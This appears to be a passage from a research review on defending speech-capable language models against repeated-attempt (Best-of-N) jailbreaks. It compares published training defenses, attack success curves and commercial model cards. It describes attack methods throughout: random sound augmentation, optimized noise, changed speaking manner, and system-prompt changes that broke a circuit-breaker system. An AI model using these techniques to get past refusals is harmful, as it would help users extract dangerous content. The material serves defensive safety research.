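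Irpan and colleagues suggest combining this with training the model to begin a refusal partway through a compliant answer. That could help against repeated attempts. If sampling occasionally produces a compliant opening, a model that can still refuse afterward will fail less often.

Activation-level training is more complicated, because changing the speed of a recording changes its length. The hundredth vector from the clean audio and the hundredth from the faster version then represent different parts of the sentence. Shah and colleagues faced a similar problem, since their clean and rewritten requests had no words in common at the end. They compared only the last six or so tokens before the answer, which mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's turn. In an audio model that places such markers after the sound, they would be identical for every version of a recording:

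E[‖*h*(*t*(*x*)) − *h*₀(*x*)‖²], averaged over the layers and the markers after the audio

In the loss term for harmless prompts, Shah and colleagues paired each prompt with itself. A speech developer should instead pair clean harmless recordings with augmented ones, so that the model also learns to keep answering when the sound changes.

Neither design should apply to every harmless request. If someone asks what music is playing in the background, the right answer changes when the program adds music, so questions about the sound itself need targets that match the altered recording. Irpan and colleagues warn that consistency training might teach a model to ignore too much, and speech carries more information outside the words than text does.

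Activation-level consistency is also limited because even a perfect match makes an augmented recording only as safe as the clean one. An attacker could still resubmit the clean request until the model happens to comply. Plain resubmission sometimes succeeded in the 2024 experiments, so even perfect consistency would have cut success after 500 attempts only to about a third of its value on GPT-4o and a fifth on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Output-level training can go further because the developer keeps only refusals as targets, which trains the model to refuse every time. With the activation-level method, the developer would first have to make the model refuse the clean recordings more reliably.

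## Results of robustness training in speech models

The published experiment closest to augmented refusal training is by Alexos and colleagues, who trained speech models to refuse harmful requests in recordings whose sound had been changed. But they chose the changes through an optimized search, and most other training defenses for speech don't alter the recordings. These studies also mostly measure attack success on a single attempt, so they show that training can make a speech model safer, but not how long the improvement would last against a persistent attacker.

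### Training on optimized sounds

Alexos and colleagues connected an audio encoder to two versions of FLAN-T5, a family of text models from Google. The smaller version has 0.8 billion parameters and the larger has 3 billion, so both are tiny by current standards. The test used 66 synthetic recordings of harmful questions that the models had not met in training. An attacker with full access to each model's internals adjusted every recording in 50 steps, and an automatic judge decided whether the resulting answer was safe. The results under the strongest version of this attack were:

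| Training | Safe answers, smaller model | Safe answers, larger model | Relevant answers, smaller model | Relevant answers, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 4.5% | 12.1% | 53% | 78% |
| Ordinary safety fine-tuning | 7.6% | 48.5% | 69% | 83% |
| Adversarial, 25,000 harmless examples | 25.8% | 18.2% | 75% | 77% |
| Adversarial, 50,000 harmless examples | 33.3% | 60.6% | 79% | 84% |
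| Adversarial, 160,000 harmless examples | 19.7% | 71.2% | 81% | 86% |

The paper's main claim is that adversarial training improves safety by 45% to 300% relative to ordinary safety fine-tuning. The best adversarial training raised safe answers from 32 to 47 out of 66 on the larger model and from 5 to 22 on the smaller one. The attack's success rate fell from 52% to 29% on the larger model and from 92% to 67% on the smaller one. With only 66 questions, the 95% margin of error on the larger model's 23-point gain is about 16 points. The judge detected only 65% of the unsafe answers in a human-labeled sample, so the true safety rates are probably lower for every version.

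Training on altered audio may not account for all of the improvement in safety. With 25,000 harmless examples, the larger adversarially trained model did much worse than the one with ordinary safety fine-tuning, and with 160,000 it did much better. This increase in harmless speech raised its safety rate by 53 points, more than twice the gap that the paper attributes to adversarial training. The ordinary baseline appears to have been trained on the harmful recordings alone, without the matching harmless speech needed for a controlled comparison.

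The relevance figures give the share of answers that were on topic, apparently for the same 66 harmful questions, so they aren't a good measure of helpfulness. Alexos and colleagues did not report how often the trained models refused harmless requests.

The benefit also depended on the strength of the attack. On the larger model, adversarial training cut unsafe answers by a factor of about three under the weakest attack, from 19% to 6%, but by less than a factor of two under the strongest, from 52% to 29%. Either factor could be a poor estimate of the improvement against an attack the team didn't test, such as random changes to speed and pitch.

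Alexos and colleagues plotted safety against the number of attack steps, but each step refines the previous sound instead of drawing a new one, as a Best-of-N attempt would. On most of the models, the attack stopped improving by about 100 steps, which suggests that the search had converged. Other sounds could still succeed on the questions where it failed.

Without any attack, the larger model answered all 66 questions safely after adversarial training, compared with 64 after ordinary safety fine-tuning. A perfect score on 66 questions is still compatible with an average failure rate of up to 4.4%, which is far too high to protect against repeated attempts.

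### Training against drift inside the model

Another approach is to disturb the model's internal activity during training, without altering the sound. Huang, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Rebellion*, did this with audio reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They noticed that an attack moves the model's internal activity away from where it would be for the original recording, and they called the distance "representation drift". Their method trains the model to reason about safety and refuse even under the most damaging drift of a given size:

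min over *w* of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of [α × safety loss(*w*, ε) + (1 − α) × harmless loss(*w*)]

Here *w* is the model's weights, ε is the drift and ρ is its maximum size. The constant α sets the balance between safety examples and harmless ones. At each training step, the program calculates which direction of drift would raise the safety loss fastest, adds a drift of size ρ in that direction, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss despite the drift. This takes one additional gradient calculation per step, which is far less computation than the 30 to 50 that Alexos and colleagues needed for each recording.

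Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2-Audio, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 safety examples and 2,000 harmless ones, all with written reasoning. They compared the result with ordinary reasoning training, which uses the same data without the drift. They tested with plain harmful questions, rephrased ones, and AdvWave, an attack that adds optimized noise to the end of the recording and requires access to the model's internals. The table gives the share of harmful answers.

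| Model | Plain questions | Rephrased questions | AdvWave, standard length | AdvWave, four times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.3% | 68.6% | 90.0% | not reported |
| Ordinary reasoning training | 0% | 50.6% | 26.3% | 90.0% |
| Rebellion | 0% | 0% | 1.3% | 32.5% |

Both trained models answered 36.3% of spoken mathematics problems correctly, and Rebellion did slightly better on biology questions (46.1% against 43.6%). So the additional safety didn't reduce accuracy on these tests, though accuracy doesn't measure whether a model has started refusing harmless requests.

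The middle row shows that testing a trained model only on clean recordings can miss vulnerabilities. Ordinary reasoning training eliminated harmful answers to plain questions, but half of the rephrased questions still got harmful answers. Even when safety examples made up 90% of the loss, AdvWave succeeded more than half the time.

With the longest noise, 65% of Rebellion's answers began with "Sure", but only 32.5% were harmful. Huang and colleagues found that the model sometimes agreed at first, then returned to reasoning about safety and refused. They call this "thinking twice", and such late refusals could help against repeated attempts. But these figures suggest that the model recovered only about half the times it began by agreeing. If its chance of recovering were the same on every request, each *p* would only halve.

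In principle, this method could also protect against random augmentation. Changing the pitch or adding music also moves the model's internal activity, and training on the worst drift within a certain distance should cover every smaller drift. But Huang and colleagues didn't measure how far ordinary sound changes move the model, and one gradient step only approximates the worst case. Developers also can't keep increasing the distance until it covers every change. When Huang and colleagues made the distance, ρ, ten times larger, AdvWave's success rate rose back to 28.8%, slightly above the rate for ordinary reasoning training, and accuracy on biology fell to 38.7%. They suggest that the model could no longer learn to refuse under such a large disturbance.

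### Training without altered recordings

Some developers may have no harmful speech to train on. Lu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SEA*, replaced it with artificial versions of the vectors that an audio encoder produces. They started with the vectors for silence and adjusted them until the model described them as containing a particular harmful activity, which took about 12 seconds per example on one consumer graphics card. They then fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio on 3,000 examples that combined these vectors with text.

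The experiments used two kinds of fine-tuning. Imitation trains the model to reproduce a safe answer, while preference training teaches it to favor a safe answer over an unsafe one. In the main tests, only the harmful phrase was spoken, and the rest of the question was typed. One version added three seconds of white noise before the phrase. The first three columns of the table show the share of unsafe answers, and the last shows a helpfulness score from 0 to 10 on spoken tasks.

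| Training | Spoken phrase | Noise, then phrase | Whole request spoken | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 34.3% | 7.7% | 5.47 |
| Text only, imitation | 21.4% | 16.5% | 4.8% | 5.58 |
| Text only, preference | 18.9% | 35.6% | 4.9% | 5.58 |
| Artificial audio, imitation | 1.7% | 1.8% | 2.2% | 4.87 |
| Artificial audio, preference | 3.2% | 4.2% | 4.6% | 5.57 |

The results in the noise column are probably the most encouraging for augmented refusal training. The artificial vectors didn't imitate noisy recordings, but the trained models did almost as well with noise as without it. Preference training on text alone helped a little on the clean phrase, but the benefit disappeared with noise. Refusals learned from audio, or from something the model processes as audio, therefore seem to hold up better when the sound changes than refusals learned from text alone.

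However, this is a much easier test than random augmentation. The noise came before the speech without overlapping it, and every recording received the same treatment. Lu and colleagues also had to change the typed question to refer to the end of the recording, which may explain part of the difference between the two columns.

In *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three generations of Alibaba's Qwen audio models on unaltered synthetic speech of 700 harmful and 700 harmless questions. Their method moves the model's internal representations of harmful questions toward the region that leads to a refusal, and those of harmless questions in the opposite direction.

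| Training | Harmful answers, Qwen2-Audio | Benign refusal rate, Qwen2-Audio | Harmful answers, Qwen2.5-Omni | Benign refusal rate, Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 1.3% | 8.6% | 1.7% |
| Full written answers | 19.8% | 0.7% | 12.7% | 0.3% |
| First word only | 1.3% | 10.1% | 1.5% | 6.2% |
| Reshaped representations | 2.4% | 2.1% | 1.7% | 2.2% |

These figures are for requests made entirely in speech, which the oldest of the three models doesn't support. Fine-tuning the other two on full written answers made them less safe, even though the answers were safe. Training only the first word of the response, so that responses to harmful questions began like refusals, worked much better but made the models refuse more harmless questions. Reshaping the models' representations gave most of that protection with far fewer mistaken refusals.

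Yang and colleagues made their harmless questions by changing a few words in each harmful one, so the two sets sounded alike. When they used unrelated harmless questions instead, the benign refusal rate of Qwen2-Audio after first-word training rose from 10.1% to 16.6%. A developer training refusals on augmented audio could pair questions in the same way and apply the same random sound changes to both questions in each pair.

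This is also the only one of these studies to report sampling several answers to every question. Yang and colleagues collected five, but they reported the share of all answers that were harmful, which doesn't show how the failures were distributed across questions. A rate of 2.4% could mean that 2.4% of questions failed all five times or that 12% failed once each, so the attack success rate within five attempts could be anywhere from 2.4% to 12%. The per-question counts would have given an early indication of how success grows with repeated attempts, at least on clean recordings.

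### Gains that depend on the attack

*A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) divides jailbreak defenses into changes to the model itself and external filters that act before sound reaches the language model. A newer defense combines the two by training a detector inside the model. *AEGIS* (Liao, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activity of six audio models during successful jailbreaks. A simple classifier applied partway through each model could still tell harmful inputs from harmless ones, but the probability of starting a refusal stayed near zero. The models had often retained the information that a request was harmful but did not refuse it.

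Liao and colleagues' defense leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two small additions. A gate estimates risk from the activity in a middle layer, and adapters in later layers push the model toward refusing when that estimate is above a threshold. Across six models and three collections of audio jailbreaks, the average share of unsafe answers fell from 17.9% to 0.4% when training included other examples from the same collection, and to 2.6% when training excluded the whole collection. In the first setting, the refusal rate for harmless requests rose by an average of 6.3 percentage points.

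The average was 2.6%, but results differed widely between models. On Voxtral Small, the largest of the six at 24 billion parameters, the share of unsafe answers fell only from 18.9% to 10.3% under one unfamiliar collection and from 22.8% to 13.2% under another.

If models also retain information about harm when the sound is distorted, augmented refusal training would mainly have to connect that information to a refusal, which is simpler than teaching models to recognize harm in every possible recording. But a gate that leaves the adapters off whenever the estimated risk is below a threshold could be vulnerable to repeated attempts. An attacker who submits thousands of variations needs only one that scores below the threshold and then gets a harmful answer. Liao and colleagues didn't test repeated random augmentation, and they acknowledge that they didn't test attacks designed to evade the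 defense.

Their comparison with earlier methods shows that a result on one attack can carry over poorly to another. They applied the method of Yang and colleagues to Qwen2-Audio, using their own training data. Unsafe answers fell slightly on two of the jailbreak collections, from 12.6% to 11.6% and from 42.5% to 38.7%, but rose on the third from 16.7% to 26.3%. The refusal rate on benign requests rose by 11 points. Yang and colleagues had reported a much better balance between safety and over-refusal on the same model, but they had tested plain harmful questions and warned that jailbreaks might still work.

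The same happened with a defense that doesn't retrain the model. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ALMGuard*, optimized one protective sound pattern and added it to every input, which lowered AdvWave's success rate on Qwen2-Audio to 3.1%. In tests by Liao and colleagues, ALMGuard made Qwen2-Audio slightly less safe on all three collections. Researchers may not tune a rival method as carefully as its inventors did, so these comparisons probably exaggerate the difference. Even so, a low success rate for one attack is weak evidence that another will fail, and none of these attacks uses a long series of random augmentations.

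### Safety training in commercial voice models

Companies may have trained their voice models on altered harmful speech without publishing the results. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes two voice models released in July. OpenAI says it used the same infrastructure for their safety training as for its flagship models, but it doesn't mention adding noise, changing the speed or otherwise altering the recordings used in that training.

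The card reports better behavior on spoken requests. On difficult synthetic prompts about illicit activity, the share of acceptable responses rose from 63% with the previous voice model to 97% with GPT-Live-1. On recordings from users who had agreed to share them, it rose from 74% to 97%. OpenAI built both tests around the weaknesses of its existing models, which put the older model at a disadvantage. The new models could also pass difficult work to other OpenAI models during the tests, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the voice model's own safety training.

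Internal and external testers also tried to break the models by hand, with the surrounding safety systems turned off. Their tests included "audio-specific perturbations". OpenAI reports that later rounds confirmed its fixes were robust, but doesn't give success rates or the number of attempts. A figure for the new models would have been useful because the company reported anecdotal evidence in 2024 that noise and echoes weakened GPT-4o's safety behavior.

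In the finished product, other systems check the conversation live and can interrupt an answer or end the call. OpenAI also describes monitors, in connection with biological and chemical risks, that can degrade the service after repeated abuse. These measures could make a long attack impractical even if the voice model's own attack success rate still rose just as quickly with repeated attempts. A test of the whole product would therefore not isolate the effect of training on the model.

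Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), a model card from March, has even less on this subject. It lists Google's general content policies and says that automated and human safety evaluations ran throughout and after training. It gives detailed scores for understanding speech but none for refusing harmful spoken requests. For training data and risk mitigations, it refers readers to the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, which Flash Live is based on.

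Both companies have since released newer voice models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists a card for Gemini 3.8 Audio from September 2026, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists one for GPT-Live-1.1.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained an audio model to refuse requests under the Best-of-N mix of audio augmentations and then measured how the attack success rate changes as the number of attempts grows. A May 2026 survey by Feng and colleagues lists three training-based defenses for audio models, one each by Alexos, Lu and Yang and their colleagues, but none of them trains on random augmentations. Feng and colleagues also ran Best-of-N attacks on defended models, but the defenses were an input filter and a cautionary prompt.

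The existing results can't fill this gap, because a test with one attempt per request can't distinguish a shift from flattening. In the earlier example of three equal groups of requests, with a *p* of 0.1, 0.003 and 0.0001, dividing every *p* by ten (a shift) and squaring every *p* (flattening) give almost the same success rate on the first attempt.

| Training | Success on first attempt | Within 10,000 attempts | Within 100,000 attempts |
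|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| Every *p* divided by ten | 0.34% | 68% | 88% |
| Every *p* squared | 0.33% | 36% | 53% |

Trying 10,000 different requests once each would yield about 34 successes after the shift and 33 after the squaring. Nearly all would come from the easy group, where dividing by ten and squaring happen to have the same effect.

A stronger attack doesn't solve the problem if it works by optimization. It searches for a sound on which the model is especially likely to comply, whereas success under random augmentation depends on how common such sounds are. Suppose an optimized attack breaks the same 29% of requests on two trained models, but each of these requests succeeds under one random augmentation in 1,000 on the first model and one in a billion on the second. A random attacker with 7,200 attempts would break nearly all of them on the first model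 and almost none on the second.

The image experiments suggest that training on barely perceptible adjustments may also do little against changes in speed or pitch. The fall from 52% to 29% in the study by Alexos and colleagues therefore doesn't show how many more random attempts an attacker would need, and it provides no information about the slope.

Some of the missing evidence would be fairly easy to collect. Yang and colleagues and Liao and colleagues have released their code, so another team could reproduce their defended models and run the random attack on them for thousands of attempts per request. This would give the first curves of attack success against number of attempts for audio models with this kind of safety training. Measuring the effect of the augmentations would still require training new models on clean and augmented versions of the same requests.

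## Many-attempt results across models with different safety training

Until someone runs that experiment, the best evidence comes from existing models with different safety training that researchers have attacked many times per request. Almost all of this evidence concerns text. Hughes and colleagues concluded from their curves that many models had similar slopes but widely varying levels, which would mean that existing safety training mostly shifts the curve. Their figures only partly support this conclusion.

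### Six text models compared

Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the two constants, *a* and *b*, to the text results for six commercial models. The table also includes success rates from the original experiment, and its last two columns show slopes calculated from those rates over two ranges of attempts.

| Model | Level *a* | Slope *b* | Success within 100 | Success within 10,000 | Slope, 100 to 1,000 | Slope, 1,000 to 10,000 |
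|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.63 | 0.45 | 66% | 92% | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.64 | 0.49 | 64% | 95% | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | 3.64 | 0.40 | 49% | 89% | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.44 | 0.31 | 41% | 78% | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6.16 | 0.30 | 18% | 64% | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.30 | 0.26 | 11% | 50% | 0.26 | 0.24 |

(Schaeffer and colleagues label the first model Claude 3.5 Opus, apparently a mistake for Claude 3 Opus.) At 10,000 attempts, the success rates from the fitted curves are 1 to 5 percentage points higher than the published rates. Human review removed some successes from the published figures, which may explain the difference.

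The slopes vary from 0.26 to 0.49, and the models that are hardest to break tend to have the lowest ones. These differences matter a great deal at high success rates. According to the fitted constants, an attacker needs about 1,300 attempts per request to break 90% of requests on GPT-4o mini and 8.7 million on Gemini 1.5 Pro, although the second figure is a long extrapolation. If Gemini 1.5 Pro kept its own level but had GPT-4o mini's slope, 4,100 attempts would be enough.

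That calculation probably understates the effect of the difference in level, because *a* describes the first attempt, where the fit is poor. Measuring each model's level at 100 attempts instead gives a fairer split. The difference in level then multiplies the attempts needed by about 26, and the difference in slope multiplies them by about another 300.

A more direct test, which doesn't assume a power law, is to check whether the model that is harder to jailbreak needs the same multiple of the other model's attempts at every success rate, as it would after a pure shift. The multiples below are interpolated from the published rates.

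| Easier model | Harder model | Multiple at a lower success rate | Multiple at a higher success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10 (at 42%) | 9 (at 64%) |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | 3.7 (at 59%) | 5.3 (at 89%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.7 (at 18%) | 4.6 (at 50%) |
| GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.4 (at 50%) | 6.5 (at 78%) |

The first pair is close to a pure shift. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 41% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000, while Gemini 1.5 Flash reached 42% after 1,000 and 64% after 10,000. In the other three pairs, the multiple of attempts grows, so the model that is harder to jailbreak also has the flatter curve. With only 159 requests, the smaller increases could be partly chance, but the increase from 2.4 to 6.5 is hard to explain as a shift.

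The gap between two models' success rates can shrink in percentage points even as the safer model's advantage grows. The attack's success rate was 15 points lower on GPT-4o than on GPT-4o mini after 100 attempts, but only 6 points lower after 10,000, because both rates were approaching 100%. Yet the ratio of attempts needed on GPT-4o to attempts needed on GPT-4o mini was larger at the higher success rates. Likewise, if a developer reports success rates after, say, 1, 10 and 100 attempts, a closing gap between two models is compatible with a shift in the curve, or even with some flattening.

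None of these pairs isolates the effect of safety training. The models come from three companies and differ in size, training data and general ability, all of which could affect the curve. For example, a model that reads scrambled text better might comply more often because it understands more of the altered requests. Even the two pairs from a single company compare a larger model with a smaller one. The results show that slopes can differ between models, but not that refusal training caused the difference.

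### Circuit breaking under 10,000 attempts

One comparison comes closer to isolating a defense. Circuit breaking trains a model so that its internal activity is diverted when it begins to produce harmful content. Hughes and colleagues attacked a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct trained this way, and the attack success rate after 10,000 text attempts was 52%, compared with 94% for an ordinary Llama model of the same size. (They call the ordinary model Llama 3 in one place and Llama 3.1 in another, so the two may not share exactly the same starting point.)

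The drop from 94% to 52% is large, but two endpoints are not enough to determine how the curve changed. A shift could produce the drop if the attacker needed between 110 times as many attempts (with a slope of 0.5) and 2,600 times as many (with a slope of 0.3). Making a random 45% of requests immune would also produce it, as would various combinations of shift and flattening.

Hughes and colleagues also ranked the requests for each model by how many attempts they took to succeed, with those that never succeeded tied for last place. The rankings for most pairs of text models had correlations of 0.6 to 0.8, about as high as could be expected, since repeated runs on GPT-4o mini gave 0.78 and 0.86. The circuit-breaking model's ranking had a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.5 with the others, which they take as a sign of "qualitatively different protection".

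If training only divided every *p* by the same number, the requests would stay in the same order and the correlation shouldn't fall much. Ties among the 48% of requests that never succeeded might lower it somewhat. But about half the requests also never succeeded on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Hughes and colleagues single out only the circuit-breaking model as unusual. Circuit breaking therefore probably helped with some requests much more than with others.

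Uneven protection isn't the same as flattening, though. A simple way to separate them is to write each request's success probability after training in terms of its probability before:

log *p*(after) = *g* × log *p*(before) − *k* + scatter

Here *k* is a general improvement, *g* is the exponent from the earlier model of flattening (a value of 1 gives only a shift), and the scatter is variation between requests from other causes. Changing *k*, or changing *g* from 1 to 2, keeps the requests in the same order. The rank correlation falls only because of the scatter, so it is almost no evidence about *g*. Circuit breaking could have changed the order while improving results on hard and easy requests equally on average, or even improving them more on the easy ones.

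How the random scatter in benefit affects the slope depends on the disputed shape of the curve. If the curve is a true power law, the scatter leaves the slope unchanged for large N. If log *p* is normally distributed, as Biroli argues, the scatter widens that distribution and flattens the curve. For example, if *g* is 1 and the correlation between log *p* before and after training is 0.7, the spread of difficulty grows by a factor of about 1.4 and the slope at any given success rate falls by 30%. Estimating *g* and the scatter directly would require success counts for the same requests on the same model with and without circuit breaking.

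Hughes and colleagues also attacked Cygnet, a commercial system from the security company Gray Swan that combines circuit breaking with undisclosed defenses. The standard text attack succeeded on only 5% of requests, with up to 6,000 attempts each. Success rose to 67% when the team also changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. A developer who had tested only the standard attack would therefore have greatly overestimated the protection. Of the answers that the judge flagged, 90% included a notice that the model had been short-circuited, but some harmful information appeared before the notice.

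### Adversarial training and the attacker's compute

Other researchers have measured the effect of training more systematically, mostly on classifiers instead of models that write answers. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) trained language models of many sizes to sort text into two categories, such as spam and legitimate email. An attack succeeded if adding a short string to an example made the model misclassify it. They measured the attacker's and defender's effort in compute, the number of arithmetic operations each side uses.

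Each round of adversarial training consisted of attacking 200 examples, adding the results to a growing pool, and training the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean text. On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. But success still rose smoothly with the attacker's effort, so the training made the attack harder without stopping it.

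Howe and colleagues then calculated how much compute an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. For a model of a given size, doubling the training compute always less than doubled the attack compute. If attack compute grew with the square root of training compute, for instance, the defender would need four times as much training compute to double the attack compute. The balance shifted toward the defender in larger models, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders might eventually gain the advantage if that trend continues.

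A cost that rises by some multiple resembles a shift, but a calculation at one success rate can't show whether the multiple is the same at other rates.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalyzed the released data with a different question. He asked how much defense compute it takes to bring attack success down to 10% or less on models of different sizes, and he registered his method before examining the results. On the spam task, with *M* as the number of parameters in the model,

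defense compute needed ∝ *M*⁰·⁶⁰

with a 95% interval for the exponent of 0.42 to 0.78. The largest of the eight models had about 340 times as many parameters as the smallest, but needed only about 33 times as much compute to defend. As a share of the compute used for the model's original training, the cost fell from about 0.3% to 0.03%. Estimates for three other tasks were between 0.35 and 0.49.

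The exponent of 0.60 describes scaling with model size, not with the number of attempts, so it is unrelated to the slope *b*. One weakness of the estimate is that the training recipe changed with model size. The smallest model went through 60 rounds and the largest only 5, with attacks that grew stronger at different rates. Among the four smallest models, which shared a recipe, the exponent was 0.25, but the interval ran from −0.37 to 0.87.

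The figures above all come from models trained against GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients to choose the added text. Howe and colleagues also trained models against strings of random tokens. This is the closest of their attacks to random augmentation, so its results are the most relevant to augmented training. In Canale's tests, no model trained on random tokens reached the 10% target against GCG. The lowest attack success rates were between 15% and 35%, depending on the task. In the original study, training on random tokens reduced GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, but it helped large models less.

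As in the image experiments, failing against an optimized attack doesn't mean that such training would fail against the random changes a Best-of-N attacker uses. Howe and colleagues found that training against GCG carried over to a weaker search-based attack. But it did not carry over, even for the largest models, when the attacker put the added text at the beginning of the prompt instead of the end.

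### Attack cost at successive stages of training

Two models can have the same attack success rate after ten attempts even if one usually complies on the first and the other on the tenth. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by plotting success against the attacker's total compute and reporting the amount needed to reach 50%. This is useful for comparing attacks, because one step of a gradient-based search can use far more compute than resubmitting a prompt. In a Best-of-N attack on a single model, however, every attempt uses roughly the same amount, so measuring compute adds little more than counting attempts.

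They applied the measure to Tulu 3, a family of open models with a published version from each stage of training. All four versions have 8 billion parameters, so size can't explain any differences between them. On each attempt, the first attack in the table disguises the request in one of eight fixed ways, chosen at random. The second uses another language model to rewrite the request after each refusal. The table gives compute in trillions of operations.

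| Training stage | Fixed disguises, success within 10 | Compute to reach 50% | Rewriting, success within 10 | Compute to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100% | 9.2 | 100% | 11.2 |
| Imitating example answers | 50% | 52.4 | 42% | not reached |
| Then preference training | 67% | 40.9 | 75% | 79.9 |
| Then reinforcement learning | 90% | 25.7 | 79% | 72.4 |

The first stage of post-training gave the most protection, and the later stages removed some of it. The final model was still harder to break than the base model, but an attacker using fixed augmentations needed only half as much compute to break it as to break the first-stage model. A developer who adds refusal training early and then continues with other training can't assume that the curve measured after refusal training still applies.

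Ehghaghi and colleagues also compared Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, with a version that had received additional reinforcement learning for safety. This is one of the few direct before-and-after comparisons in this literature, and the result depended on the attack:

- With fixed disguises, success within ten attempts barely changed, from 86% to 83%. The compute needed to reach 50% rose by about 16%.
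- With rewriting, success fell from 98% to 75%. The safety-trained model was easier to break at low budgets and harder at high ones, so the two curves crossed.
- With GCG, success rose from 36% to 67%. The authors attribute this to training on natural-language attacks, which look nothing like the strings that GCG finds.

A pure shift can't make two curves cross, because the better-defended model would need more attempts at every success rate. The rewriting result therefore looks like an example of training that helps more against persistent attackers than against casual ones. But it doesn't establish a lower *b*, because each rewritten prompt builds on earlier refusals, so the attempts aren't independent. The horizontal axis also measures compute, which depends on the length of each model's answers as well as the number of attempts.

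Ten attempts is also a very short range. In the comparison of GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the clearest sign of flattening appeared between roughly 100 and 10,000 attempts. Ehghaghi and colleagues also relied on an automatic judge.

### From text to speech

A request's difficulty seems to depend partly on the request itself, whether it is typed or spoken. Hughes and colleagues found moderate correlations between the difficulty rankings of requests in text, images and audio, although these were weaker than the correlations within one type of input.

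Schaeffer and colleagues' fitted constants cover only text attacks and don't apply to speech, because a model's resistance to text attacks is a poor guide to its resistance to audio attacks. After 7,200 attempts, text attacks had succeeded on 87% of requests for GPT-4o and 61% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Audio attacks succeeded on 71% for both models.

Final success rates aren't enough to determine the missing slopes either. DiVA ended at 87% on audio and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 59%. If both had a slope of 0.3, Gemini 1.5 Pro would need about 85 times as many attempts as DiVA to reach the same success rate. If both had a slope of 0.45, it would need about 19 times as many. If their slopes differed, as those of the text models do, the multiple would vary with the success rate.

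Some evidence also suggests that refusals in text and speech fail for different reasons. Hughes and colleagues collected 164 introductions that made Gemini 1.5 Flash more likely to comply when placed before a harmful request, and tried each one both typed and spoken. On average, the attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time in text and 33.8% in audio, and 161 of the 164 worked better when spoken. An introduction's success rates in text and audio were only weakly correlated (0.26). A developer who used text attacks to decide which weaknesses to fix would have missed many of the most important ones in speech.

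Circuit breaking is a good candidate for a direct test in speech, because DiVA is built from Llama 3 8B Instruct, the same model that the circuit-breaking version started from. Training DiVA's audio components onto both the original model and the circuit-breaking version, and attacking both with the same recordings, would show whether a defense learned in text changes the curve for speech in the same way as it does for text.

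## Unseen sound changes, refusals of harmless speech and later fine-tuning

Augmented refusal training lowers a request's *p* for the kinds of sound change that it samples, but an attacker can draw from others. Even a small gap in coverage limits what the training can achieve. Suppose a share *w* of the attacker's recordings have changes that training never sampled. Then

*p* = (1 − *w*) × *p*(covered) + *w* × *p*(uncovered)

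If training makes the model perfectly safe under the covered changes and has no effect on the others, *p* falls only to *w* × *p*(uncovered). If *w* is one tenth and the requests were equally easy under both kinds of change, every *p* is divided by ten. Training that would impose a ceiling against covered changes alone therefore gives only a tenfold shift against this mixture. It does not lower *p* at all for an attacker who uses only uncovered changes.

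The training would probably carry over to some unfamiliar sound changes. It is hard to guess how far, since image classifiers trained on pixel changes gained almost no robustness to rotations.

An obvious response is to train on a wider range of changes than any attacker is likely to use, but this has a cost too. If no recording is more than *R* times as likely to come from the attacker's program as from the developer's, each failure counts at most *R* times as heavily for the attacker, so

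*p*(attacker) ≤ *R* × *p*(training)

Suppose the developer varies six properties evenly, each over twice the attacker's range. *R* is then 2⁶, or 64, and a *p* of 1 in 10,000 in training could be as high as about 1 in 156 for the attacker if every failure falls within the attacker's narrower range. If the developer's range leaves out part of the attacker's, *R* is infinite and the formula gives no guarantee.

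### Changing the waveform or the way the words are spoken

The augmentations in a Best-of-N attack alter the waveform of an existing recording. An attacker can also change how someone speaks the words, for example with a different accent, emotion or apparent age. These changes require a new recording, usually from a text-to-speech program, so training that only augments existing recordings won't cover them.

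In May 2026, Feng and colleagues compared the two approaches on ten open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. They used synthetic speech of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench, a public test collection. They tried each harmful request 20 times, first with the standard recording and then with 19 random variations. A transcription program checked that the words remained intelligible. The models always chose the most likely next word, so nearly all of the added successes came from the variations in sound rather than repeated sampling.

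The team also tested two defenses that leave the model's weights unchanged. One was a system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful spoken requests and answer harmless ones. The other was an input filter, a small classifier that blocks recordings it labels as malicious.

| Defense | Standard recording | Waveform changes, 20 attempts | Changes of speaking manner, 20 attempts | Benign refusal rate |
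|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 22.3% | 45.8% | 17.1% |
| Input filter | 4.4% | 18.9% | 44.1% | 30.7% |
| Defensive system prompt | 0.3% | 2.2% | 9.8% | 46.1% |

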